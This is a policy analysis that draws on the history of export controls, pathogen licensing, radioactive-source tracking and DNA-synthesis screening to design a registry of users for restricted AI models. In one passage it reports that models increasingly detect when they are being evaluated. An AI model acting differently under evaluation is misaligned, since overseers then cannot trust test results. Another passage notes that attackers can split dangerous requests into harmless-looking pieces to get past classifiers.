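For encryption, officials based the threshold on key length, because software has no speed to measure. The key is the secret number that unlocks a scrambled message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many.

For much of the 1990s, US law treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could sell mass-market programs abroad fairly freely if the keys were no longer than about 40 bits, but usually needed a licence for anything stronger. Netscape therefore offered its web browser with strong encryption to Americans and with weak encryption to everyone else. Meanwhile PGP, a free American program for encrypting email, was spreading over the internet. The export rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters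 published its source code as a book, carried copies abroad and scanned them. Online shopping and banking also needed strong encryption in every country. In 2000 the government began to allow exports of most retail products, whatever the key length, after a single technical review.

Later, for part of the 2010s, a company had to register with BIS before it could export many common encryption products that it had classified itself. On the form, the company named a contact person, described the kinds of products it made, and stated whether it used non-standard cryptography and whether it exported source code. BIS's online system then issued a registration number. The company also sent BIS an annual list of the products it had classified itself. BIS still reviewed more sensitive items individually.

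BIS eventually abolished the registration and moved some of its questions into the other filings, including the yearly list. The separate form had probably become duplicate paperwork. Companies didn't need BIS's approval to register, and a dishonest company could fill in the form as easily as an honest one.

BIS's encryption registration is the nearest precedent for registering software that almost everybody uses. It registered the makers, of whom there were far fewer, and never tried to record the users. Anyone who opened a bank's website was using encryption, so a list of users would have been close to a list of everyone online. A registry of everyone who uses a general-purpose chatbot would have the same problem of scale and would be much more intrusive than a form about a company's products.

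### The 10^26 threshold

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters, all active, would therefore exceed the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. As with MTOPS, the developer can work out the number of operations in advance.

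Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) describes the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights as the first of their kind. The rule exempted published weights, since anyone could download them, and closed models weaker than the best published one. These exemptions follow the reasoning behind the later supercomputer limits, that a licence achieves little if the buyer can get something as good without one. For chips, the rule sorted countries into three tiers, similar to the four in the 1996 computer rule.

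BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule 18 months later, in a new rule on remote access to AI chips, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 November 2026 as the scheduled date.

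By then the threshold would have missed much of what it was meant to catch. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Jared Kaplan is in a position to know, as Anthropic's chief science officer. Some of the models below the threshold advanced the frontier. If Mythos 5 was also below it, the rule would not have controlled even that model's weights.

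Costs are falling quickly too. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was dropping about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a skill that only an expensive model has this year may be available in a cheap one next year. The estimate does not measure training compute, and a regulator cannot use it to decide how far to move the threshold.

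An AI threshold comes under pressure to move both up and down. Officials kept raising the supercomputer limit because fast machines became common, and they would have the same reason to raise a limit on training compute as more developers could afford to exceed it. But developers also learn to train equally capable models with less compute, so the limit would have to fall to keep covering those models. No single number can meet both demands for long, which suggests that the problem is using training compute as the unit.

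### Thresholds by training loss, tested ability and task

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different unit, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Pachocki suggested that AI companies agree on loss limits and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The proposal concerns the pace of development, but the limits could also serve as entries on a control list. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects some gains in efficiency. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi welcomed the idea but pointed out that scores depend on the training data and on how a company divides text into tokens, which makes companies hard to compare.

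Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for success. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Yet o3 was clearly more capable, scoring 149 on a general index of ability against 137 for GPT-4.5. Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure, and to rely more on reinforcement learning if a limit covers only pretraining. Buyers did something similar when they linked computers that were each below the speed limit.

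Regulators could instead test for the ability they fear. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such a test for biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with the AI model and some without it, and the testers measure how much more often the first group succeeds. This measures the danger much more directly than a count of operations does. Regulators could use it to control a small, efficient model that helped the novices, and to exempt a huge one that didn't.

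Capability test results come late and may be wrong. A developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, but nobody can test the model until it exists. Testers may also miss an ability that users later find with better prompts or tools. Kaplan notes that models are increasingly able to detect when they are being evaluated, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, warned after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role governments and companies expected. A company that cannot see the classified hacking test under Executive Order 14409 also cannot easily contest its result.

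A threshold can also apply to the task, as in OpenAI's Daybreak, where only approved users get fuller help with malware analysis. This suits a general-purpose model such as Fable 5, because most subscribers would never need a registry entry, while a person asking for a working exploit would. The weakness is that a classifier has to recognise the dangerous task from the wording of a request, and a patient attacker can split the job into harmless-looking pieces.

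These measures work best in combination. Training compute is easy to measure, so the regulator could use it to decide which developers must submit a model for testing, with a threshold low enough to include efficient models. The test results would determine whether the model goes on the restricted list, and restrictions by task would then determine which of its users have to register. A developer could still avoid testing by staying just under the compute threshold, so the regulator would also need the power to require testing of a smaller model that looked dangerous.

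The list would also need a way to remove models. Export law has long had one in principle, the "foreign availability" assessment, which determines whether buyers can get an item of similar quality from another country, in sufficient quantity and without restriction. Commerce could have done such an assessment before raising the limit to 190,000, but senior officials told GAO that they lacked the resources.

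For AI models this check would be quite cheap. Anthropic did something like it in June 2026, when it tried the Amazon researchers' prompts on weaker models. A regulator could run its own test on the best downloadable models every few months, and take a restricted model off the list once one of them matched it on the ability in question. The regulator would then be relying on a measurement instead of a company's forecast of when rivals will catch up.

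## Checking the buyer: end-user statements, trusted customers and ownership

Once an item is on a control list, someone has to find out who wants it and whether they are telling the truth. Licensing offices rarely visit buyers before approving a sale, so for most of the history of export control their main evidence about the user has been a signed document.

### Signed promises

The end-user statement is the simplest of these documents. The company that will use the item signs it, usually together with the buyer if that is a different firm. The statement describes the item and its intended use, and the signers promise not to pass the item on without permission. The exporter can check the statement against what it knows about the customer, and the licensing office can check it against intelligence files.

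A dishonest buyer can sign an end-user statement as easily as an honest one. The signer may be a shell company, which appears on a company register but has no factory, staff or use for the goods. Even an honest signer may later go bankrupt, and the liquidator may sell the goods to anyone. The exporting country can prosecute its own exporter for a false statement, but it can seldom prosecute a foreign buyer.

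To make exporters check more than the signed statement, BIS publishes a list of "red flags", such as a customer who is reluctant to say what a product is for. It has added more specific ones for AI chips, such as a customer who orders far more chips than one person could use but gives only a home address, or a sale where nobody can say where the chips will be installed. Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter that ignores these signs can't easily plead ignorance.

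An official of the importing country, often in the defence or trade ministry, signs an end-user certificate or certifies the buyer's signature on it. The exporting government can ask that ministry, through its embassy, whether the certificate is genuine. This catches forgeries only if the exporting government asks, and it doesn't help when the certificate is genuine but the government that issued it doesn't keep its word. In 1999 Ukraine exported 68 tonnes of weapons to Burkina Faso, relying on a certificate from that country's defence ministry. UN investigators later found that the weapons had gone on to Liberia, which was under an arms embargo.

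The most thorough version came from CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls against the Soviet bloc until 1994. A West German firm that wanted an American machine first promised its government that it would bring the machine into West Germany and not re-export it without permission. The government then issued an import certificate, which the firm sent to the American seller to support the licence application. When the machine arrived, West German customs issued a delivery verification, which went back to the seller and could then go to the US authorities.

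This was an improvement, because the buyer had made its promise to an authority that could prosecute it at home, and officials, rather than the buyer, confirmed the delivery. But customs officers certified only that the machine had entered the country. They did not follow it to the factory, and the firm could resell it the next month or turn out to be a front for someone else. Forgery was still possible because private parties handled the papers. The procedure also required the buyer's government to cooperate, and many governments outside CoCom did not.

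### Approving a customer once

Examining every shipment is wasteful if the same factory orders parts every month. In 2007 BIS created the Validated End-User (VEU) programme, beginning with China. Once a customer is approved, exporters can send it specified items without individual licences. An applicant describes its business and owners, lists the items it wants and how it will use them, and gives the address of every site that will receive them. It also agrees in writing to keep records and to admit US officials. A committee of officials from several departments decides whether to approve the applicant.

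This is closer to an AI end-user registry than an ordinary licence is, because BIS approves the customer instead of the transaction. But BIS no longer reviews each sale, so more depends on the visits. In 2008 GAO found that the United States and China had not agreed on how to conduct on-site reviews of validated customers. The companies had consented, but US officials could not inspect a factory in Shanghai without the Chinese government's cooperation. BIS had stopped requiring individual licences before it secured the inspections meant to make up for them.

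In 2023 the Biden administration expanded the programme to let a few foreign chipmakers, including Samsung and SK Hynix, supply their Chinese factories with most American tools and software without licences. BIS ended this in August 2025 and gave the companies 120 days to get ordinary licences, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. It intended to grant licences for running existing factories, but not for expanding or upgrading them.

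BIS called the arrangement a loophole and objected that no US-owned factory in China had the same privilege, but it did not accuse the chipmakers of misusing anything. A company can therefore lose trusted status because policy has changed, and a chipmaker can't move a factory in 120 days. A hospital that had built its security work around a restricted AI model would be similarly exposed. A registry should probably treat removal for misconduct separately from removal for policy reasons, because the first may have to be immediate, while the second can usually wait for the user to make other arrangements.

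In October 2024 BIS extended the idea to foreign data centres. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that an approved centre might have to admit US inspectors, and that BIS could bar it from providing computing power above set limits to "entities or countries of concern". The centre could move its chips only to another approved site of the same company. The authorisation would have been a useful precedent because it attached conditions to the customer's own customers, but BIS abolished it in November 2026.

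Approval in advance has survived elsewhere. The rule that abolished it also requires a licence for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates, but exempts deals involving only preapproved entities (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). In July, BIS had approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive such chips without licences. In the announcement, BIS praised the country's military partnership with the United States and noted its commitment to invest in American AI infrastructure, but neither is evidence of how a particular data centre screens its customers.

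### Names and owners

Screening lists instead name the customers that an exporter must refuse or needs a licence to supply. American exporters can search most of these lists at once in the government's Consolidated Screening List. The search takes a few seconds, but it finds only companies that have been listed. Traditionally, the Entity List's restrictions did not extend to an unlisted, legally separate subsidiary, even if a listed company owned all of it.

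BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, also known as the 50-percent rule. It automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. The rule adds their stakes together, so in an example from National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, two listed companies that own 30 and 20 percent of a firm reach the threshold. The rule also applies down the ownership chain, so if that firm owns half of a distributor, the distributor is covered too, even though the listed companies' combined economic share in it is only 25 percent.

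The test depends on ownership rather than control. A listed company could hold 49 percent of a firm and appoint its whole board without automatically bringing it under the rule, although BIS treats a significant minority stake as a red flag that calls for more checking. Shareholdings can at least be counted, whereas lawyers can reasonably disagree about who controls a company. BIS modelled the test on one that the Treasury has long used for financial sanctions, so many compliance departments already know how to apply it. Their main difficulty is that no government list includes all these affiliates, so exporters have to research the owners themselves.

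For now they don't have to. BIS suspended the rule for a year after it had been in force for about six weeks, and in November 2026 extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The reason was probably diplomatic. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), the United States had agreed to suspend the rule if China suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports. The law firm stresses that the rule has not been repealed, so it will return in January unless BIS acts again.

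Advanced AI chips have had a broader ownership test since November 2023. An exporter needs a licence if the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the customer itself is. The end of the AI Diffusion Rule left some doubt about whether this still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did. The test covers parents that are not on any list, but it also applies regardless of the parent's business, so exporters need the same licence to supply a toy company's subsidiary as a missile maker's.

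### From chips to rented computing

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently still rent time on them in other countries. As controls on sales to China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this partly to data centres built to serve customers in China, and probably also to smuggling.

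Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that the US government require cloud companies to check any customer using enough computing power to develop a frontier model, much as banks check people who open accounts. They saw an advantage over controls on sales, because a cloud company, like the provider of a hosted model, can cut a customer off at any time. The threshold would change with the technology so that most developers would never fall under the scheme.

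The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal, which drew the privacy objections from the Center for Democracy & Technology, was broader because it covered foreign cloud customers in general. It would have required cloud companies to report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. An American cloud company would also have had to make sure that its foreign resellers checked their customers, and to stop supplying resellers that didn't. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement.

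Congress took up the question in the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because its advisory opinions did not treat rented computing as an export.

Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The recipient must have procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also list any remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies have their headquarters there. This list is a small registry of computing users, but the applicant draws it up before the chips arrive, and the users can change afterwards.

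The interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. Its new section 744.24 requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. A company counts as from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there.

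TPP, like the old MTOPS, is a theoretical speed that a seller can work out from the specifications. It is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 scores 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit. Five of Nvidia's newer GB200 racks are enough to exceed it.

This is little computing power by the standards of AI development. Dividing 12 million by 16 gives 750,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent of that peak, a realistic rate for training, a customer would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule. WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low". BIS is therefore asking about many customers who could not train a frontier model on the computing power they rent, though they could run a finished one for many users.

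To show that it doesn't know of a prohibited use, a supplier must get information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS treats this as a red flag and presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must then resolve the doubt before shipping, or get a licence. Without this presumption, suppliers would be safest not asking about the data centre's customers.

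The obligation continues after delivery. If an overseas data centre later gives a Chinese-owned company more than the permitted amount of access to its chips, BIS treats the change as a transfer, and the data centre needs a licence even if the chips never leave the building. Anyone who ships chips without a licence must warn the recipient of this rule in writing, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Data centres that were already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

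The rule also has large gaps. It does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data centre, because those chips have not been exported. And it exempts computing used only to rank or recommend products and content, as online shops do, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS.

Its legal basis is also questionable. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for all of it without an act of Congress. BIS also maintains that a 2023 control already covered chips sent to a data centre where a company from an embargoed country was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. It has invited companies that broke this rule to report themselves, which is awkward because its published advice had long suggested that the rule did not cover such shipments.

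### A Dutch customer with a parent in Shenzhen

In a hypothetical case, a company in Portugal has 3,000 H100 chips at two data centres, in Lisbon and Porto, which share workloads. A Dutch robotics firm rents 500 chips in Lisbon and 300 in Porto. The firm is not on any screening list and all its staff work in Eindhoven, but its ultimate parent is headquartered in Shenzhen.

The Lisbon chips total about 7.9 million TPP and the Porto chips about 4.7 million. Each site is below the limit, but BIS counts linked data centres together, which gives 12.7 million. To continue the contract after 17 February, the Portuguese company needs a licence from BIS in Washington. It could avoid needing one by reducing the contract to 750 chips, or about 11.9 million TPP.

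Now suppose the Portuguese company keeps the Dutch contract as it is and orders another 1,000 chips from an American server maker, to serve a group of hospitals. If the server maker asks about its customers and the company discloses the Dutch contract, the server maker seems to need a licence even though the new chips are for the hospitals, because the rule depends on whom the data centre serves, not on which chips it uses. If the company refuses to answer, citing confidentiality, the server maker is hardly better off, because BIS will presume that it knows whom the data centre serves.

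The older control would not apply, because the Dutch firm uses only 27 percent of the chips. If the Portuguese company had 1,500 chips instead of 3,000, the Dutch firm's share would be 53 percent. On BIS's reading, the original sale might then have needed a licence as early as 2023, if the seller knew who the main user would be.

A Spanish reseller might also rent the 800 chips and supply them to the Dutch firm. The result is the same, because the rule covers access through an intermediary, as National Law Review notes. It also covers a customer with no Chinese owner that trains models for a Chinese company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists "an opaque reseller or broker arrangement" among the possible triggers for the licence requirement. It advises data centres to write contracts that prohibit resale to restricted countries and let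 them audit and suspend customers.

### Resellers and shared accounts

An applicant who tells an AI provider how she plans to use a restricted model is making an end-user statement. This statement is more useful than a paper one because the provider can compare it with what she later asks the model to do. The provider is less able to judge whether a foreign employer is genuine. A company in California can't easily tell a real Finnish water utility from a shell company with a good website, but a Finnish agency responsible for water or cybersecurity can.

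Such an agency could vouch for the utility directly to the provider. That would keep the best feature of the import certificate while leaving the applicant no document to forge. The provider would still have to decide which governments to trust.

BIS can ignore customers below the chip rule's size threshold because training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of chips. An AI provider cannot safely skip the check on light users for tasks like writing exploits, because one person with an ordinary account might get a working exploit in an afternoon.

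Ownership checks carry over better, at least for organisations. A registry entry could name the ultimate parent, and a change of owner could trigger a new review before the normal expiry date. It is harder to decide whether a foreign parent should disqualify a firm. The Dutch robotics firm needs to defend its networks like any other company, and its security staff may have no contact with its parent in Shenzhen. In such cases, a provider could ask for more evidence or offer a lower level of access instead of refusing outright.

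Resellers are the most serious problem. Many people use AI models through a cloud platform or another company's product, and the provider may see thousands of users as a single customer. OpenAI's ban on reselling Daybreak access avoids this, but it excludes small organisations that buy security as a finished product because they have no one to run a specialised model. Anthropic lets partners offer Mythos 5 in their products, so it must rely at least partly on those partners to know who the end users are.

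The presumption in the chip rule would suit this situation well. A reseller that could not show how it checked its users would not get the restricted model. Resellers would fairly object that their customer lists are valuable and that the AI provider may be a competitor. An independent verifier could hold the names and give each approved user a code, which the reseller would attach to that user's requests. The provider could then block one user without learning who it was or cutting off the reseller's other customers.

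Shared accounts are a smaller version of the same problem. If six analysts at a bank use one login, the provider can't tell from its log which of them asked for an exploit, and an analyst who leaves may still know the password. Requiring each person to sign in through the employer's own system solves much of this, because closing an analyst's work account then also ends their access to the model.

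It doesn't stop an approved user from deliberately letting someone else use her account. The provider could look for unusual patterns, such as activity in two countries at once or at all hours, but an AI agent she left running overnight on a remote server would produce the same pattern. The provider would therefore have to ask her who was using the account. If she could not or would not say, it could assume the worst until she did, as BIS does with a data centre that does not respond.

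## Licensing people and laboratories: pathogens, radioactive sources and synthetic DNA

Export offices mostly check companies, but a US laboratory that works with anthrax also needs government approval for each person with access to it. This makes the Federal Select Agent Program probably the closest existing model for an AI end-user registry. The programme began in 2003. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs it jointly with the Department of Agriculture, which handles diseases of animals and plants. "Select agents" are the pathogens and toxins it lists, such as Ebola virus, ricin and foot-and-mouth disease virus. At the end of 2024 the programme covered 230 institutions and 8,902 people.

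### From application to renewal

A university that wants to study plague bacteria files a form that lists the bacterium, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. Inspectors then compare the form with the building before the university gets its certificate. The process can take years. Two of the 15 new applications under review in 2024 dated from 2019. The programme approved one in 2024, and the applicant withdrew the other.

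The university must also appoint a responsible official, who is accountable for compliance and goes through a government security check. If the official leaves, the university can keep working with the bacteria only if it appoints another approved person, according to US federal regulations (eCFR). The company administrator who turns on OpenAI's Daybreak for colleagues has a similar role, but without the legal duties.

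Each scientist then applies for approval. The FBI searches electronic records for anything that legally bars the person, such as a serious conviction, and CDC or the Department of Agriculture decides. eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* also lets officials refuse someone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of involvement with terrorists or of being a foreign agent. The scientist can appeal a refusal. Approval lasts for at most three years, as does the university's own certificate.

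In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had convictions for crimes punishable by more than a year in prison, and three used drugs illegally. One was under indictment, and one had been the subject of a legal finding about mental capacity. Four people appealed unsuccessfully.

The small number of refusals doesn't prove that the check is useless, since people who expect to fail probably don't apply. But all 18 refusals were based on a person's past or legal status, so someone with a clean record who was planning a first crime would have passed.

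Two details of the rule would suit AI companies. A scientist can have her approval shared with another registered laboratory for a set period, and her own responsible official must tell the host immediately if she loses access. AI companies could recognise each other's checks in the same way, so a consultant wouldn't have to show her passport to each one. The rule also treats anyone who could get hold of an agent as having access, even if they never touch it, so by the same standard everyone who knows the password to a shared AI account would count as a user.

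The programme keeps a national database of who holds which agents, where, and for what work. Keeping it accurate takes a lot of effort. In 2024 officials reviewed and approved 960 amendments, 551 of which changed the description of a scientist's work. Laboratories need permission in advance to move an agent to another laboratory or to do a few kinds of experiment, such as some that could make a pathogen resistant to drugs. The engineer at the Finnish water utility might change tasks every week, so an AI registry would have to describe her purpose broadly, or its record of her work would always be out of date.

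Institutions reported nine losses of agents in 2024 and no thefts. In one case the institution recovered the missing material. The programme attributed the other eight to record-keeping errors, such as using up a sample without updating the inventory. Inventories are a weak control for microbes because someone can take a little from a vial and grow more without changing the vial count.

Inspections are much more frequent than in export control. The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 in 2024, nearly one for each institution, and some were unannounced. It did not suspend or revoke any registrations that year. Laboratories probably comply mainly because they could lose their registration if they neither fix a serious problem within 30 days nor agree a plan to fix it. The programme also has to report its findings quickly for inspections to be useful. In 2025 it issued 164 final inspection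 reports, 88 percent of them within its target of 30 working days.

These requirements may discourage some scientists. The number of registered institutions has fallen in most years since 2015, and 105 withdrew between 2015 and 2024. The three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. But an executive order reproduced by CustomsMobile recorded concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage legitimate research. The order directed officials to identify the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, now called Tier 1. About half of the registered institutions work with at least one Tier 1 agent.

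### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The Justice Department later concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's main biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone. No court tested this conclusion because Ivins died in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The case against him was largely circumstantial, according to Truthout's *Secret reports with security spotty many had access to anthrax*.

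If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider whose job gave him access to anthrax. A panel of mostly psychiatrists examined how he had kept that access despite a long history of mental illness. CBS News' *Panel* reports that he left this history off his annual medical forms. He named a psychiatrist on other disclosure forms and signed waivers of his medical privacy, but background investigators never interviewed the psychiatrist or read her records. In his final months at the laboratory, many colleagues saw his condition worsen and told nobody in authority.

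The panel found that his history would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance and so kept him away from anthrax, both before and after 2001, CBS News reported. It is less clear whether he held such a clearance at the time of the attacks, since the Army said it granted him one in September 2004. The Select Agent Program had started by then, but its checks didn't stop him from keeping his access to the strain used in the letters until November 2007, when the FBI raided his house.

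A separate federal panel wanted officials to check people every three years instead of every five, and to consider some mental-health indicators that the FBI was not allowed to use, according to an article posted by Rutgers NJMS. The three-year limit is now in the regulations. The mental-health proposal is much harder to defend, because almost none of the many people who have taken antidepressants have attacked anyone. A rule broad enough to catch Ivins would also exclude many harmless scientists and give others a reason to avoid treatment.

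A psychiatrist and colleagues knew of the warning signs about Ivins, but a criminal records check would not have revealed what they knew. An AI provider would be even less likely to learn of such signs, because it might never meet the user. It would, however, have a record of what each approved person had done with the model. The FBI had to rule out as many as 419 people who could have had access to Ivins's flask of anthrax. A provider investigating an attack could at least start with the accounts used to ask for relevant help.

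### Radioactive sources and the covert tests

Hospitals use radioactive caesium to treat blood before transfusions, and oil companies lower radioactive sources into wells to study the rock. Someone could also spread the material with explosives in a "dirty bomb". The IAEA's Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources, approved in 2003, addresses this risk. It is not binding, but it recommends that governments license sources and keep a national register of at least the two most dangerous of the IAEA's five categories. Under separate IAEA guidance, exporting governments should check that a foreign buyer is authorised to have such a source.

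In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the use of radioactive material in some states, and state regulators do so in the rest. Anyone with unescorted access to Category 1 or 2 quantities needs a background check that includes fingerprinting and an FBI criminal-records search. Unlike in the Select Agent Program, the employer then decides whether the person is trustworthy.

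The NRC's National Source Tracking System has tracked Category 1 and 2 radioactive sources since 2009. A hospital that receives one must report it by the end of the next working day, and each year it must check the system's records against the sources it holds. Category 3 sources need a licence, but the system doesn't track them.

GAO has tested these controls at least three times, using companies that existed only on paper.

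| Year | What GAO tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Whether regulators would license a fictitious company | One of two applications succeeded |
| 2016 | The same, after regulators had tightened their checks | One of three applications succeeded |
| 2022 | Whether sellers would supply Category 3 material to a buyer without a genuine licence | Two sellers agreed |

In 2007 the NRC granted the licence within about a month and without a visit. The investigators withdrew the other application when a state regulator said it would inspect their premises. The NRC then told licensing staff to visit unfamiliar applicants, or meet them in person, before licensing them. The 2016 result suggests that this helped less than regulators had hoped. GAO's tests were too small to show how often fraud would succeed, but a single success was enough to prove that a gap existed.

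The 2016 investigators also arranged two Category 3 purchases that together reached Category 2. The tracking system did not cover purchases that small, so nobody would have noticed the total. The 2022 test targeted sellers instead of regulators. Sellers of Category 1 or 2 material must confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator or in an official database, but the rules accepted weaker proof for Category 3. GAO urged the NRC to require confirmation for Category 3 immediately. The commissioners had already told their staff in late 2021 to draft a rule on this, but rulemaking takes much longer.

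An AI registry could avoid both problems at fairly low cost. A cloud platform that resells a restricted model should look up the customer in the live registry instead of accepting a certificate from them. The registry should also add up each user's access across all providers, because someone with modest access at each of five companies may have more in total than any one of them would knowingly have approved.

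### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) calls this step a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule. A careful company compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins and checks the customer.

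DNA synthesis companies check customers more closely for riskier sequences. According to Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, companies usually confirm that a customer ordering harmless DNA belongs to an institution. If the sequence resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, they often ask for documents about the institution and a signed approval from its biosafety officer. OpenAI's Daybreak likewise reserves its closer checks for people with riskier tasks.

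The main protocol for screening DNA orders is voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, agree to screen both sequences and customers. The consortium has long estimated that its members account for about 80 percent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. Some companies outside it also screen, but the consortium's protocol doesn't bind them, and a company that doesn't screen can be cheaper and faster. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines and make DNA themselves, so no outside company need see the sequence or the customer. Chan and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to build tamper-resistant screening into the machines.

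Governments have mostly relied on guidance and research funding. Under a 2024 US framework, researchers with federal grants were to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen, but the framework didn't cover customers who paid with private money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. His AI Action Plan that July called for customer verification and for companies to share data about suspicious customers. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty in the EU. Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that screening practices still varied substantially between companies.

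Even a conscientious company can miss a dangerous order, because screening software checks for similarity to known hazards. In one study that Chan and colleagues discuss, researchers used AI to redesign proteins of concern, and existing screening tools did not reliably detect the redesigned versions. The researchers disclosed the problem responsibly, and updated tools did much better. Another team obtained DNA fragments that together corresponded to controlled agents by splitting the order among several companies, each of which saw only its own part.

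Chatbots have the same weakness. In *BioTIER*, a test of which biology questions AI models refuse, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) raise the concern that someone could collect dangerous information by questioning several models with different rules. Shared logs would help in both cases, but they would also expose customers' research to competitors. The SecureDNA system reduces this problem for DNA orders by checking a sequence against a hazard database without revealing either to the other side.

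### Managed access to biological AI tools

Some AI models learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. They can predict a protein's shape or design a new one. This is useful for making vaccines but could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Chan and colleagues point out that such a model cannot recognize the user's intent or refuse a request as a chatbot can. Preventing misuse therefore depends more on whoever controls access to the model.

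Carter and Butchello propose four risk levels. The checks would depend on the risk level and on whether the user downloads the model or sends requests to a copy that the developer hosts.

| Risk level | Example | Who can download it | Who can use a hosted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General protein or genome model, not validated by experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
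| 3, medium | Designs gene-therapy viruses that avoid existing immunity | The same, with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experimental data | The same, with a specific project | The same, with a reason for access |

To count as identifiable, a user needs a working email address or telephone number and a link to a suitable institution or group. Before accepting the user's reason for access, the developer would also examine an identity document or speak to the user, and look for publications or other signs of belonging to the scientific community. For a specific project, it would check funding documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

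Above the lowest level, people who use a hosted model face a check one step lighter than those who download it, because the developer can monitor use and keep the model's safeguards in place. Hosting also helps scientists who lack the computers or skill to run the model themselves. For example, a veterinary researcher at a small Kenyan company could use a hosted Level 3 model after a fairly light check of her employer, but to download it she would need to prove her identity and explain her reasons.

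Even at Level 4, the checks are lighter than those DNA companies often make for dangerous orders. Carter and Butchello reason that a model produces only a design, which someone still has to turn into physical material. That is sensible if the company making the DNA will check the customer again; otherwise, the model's developer may be the last one able to check them.

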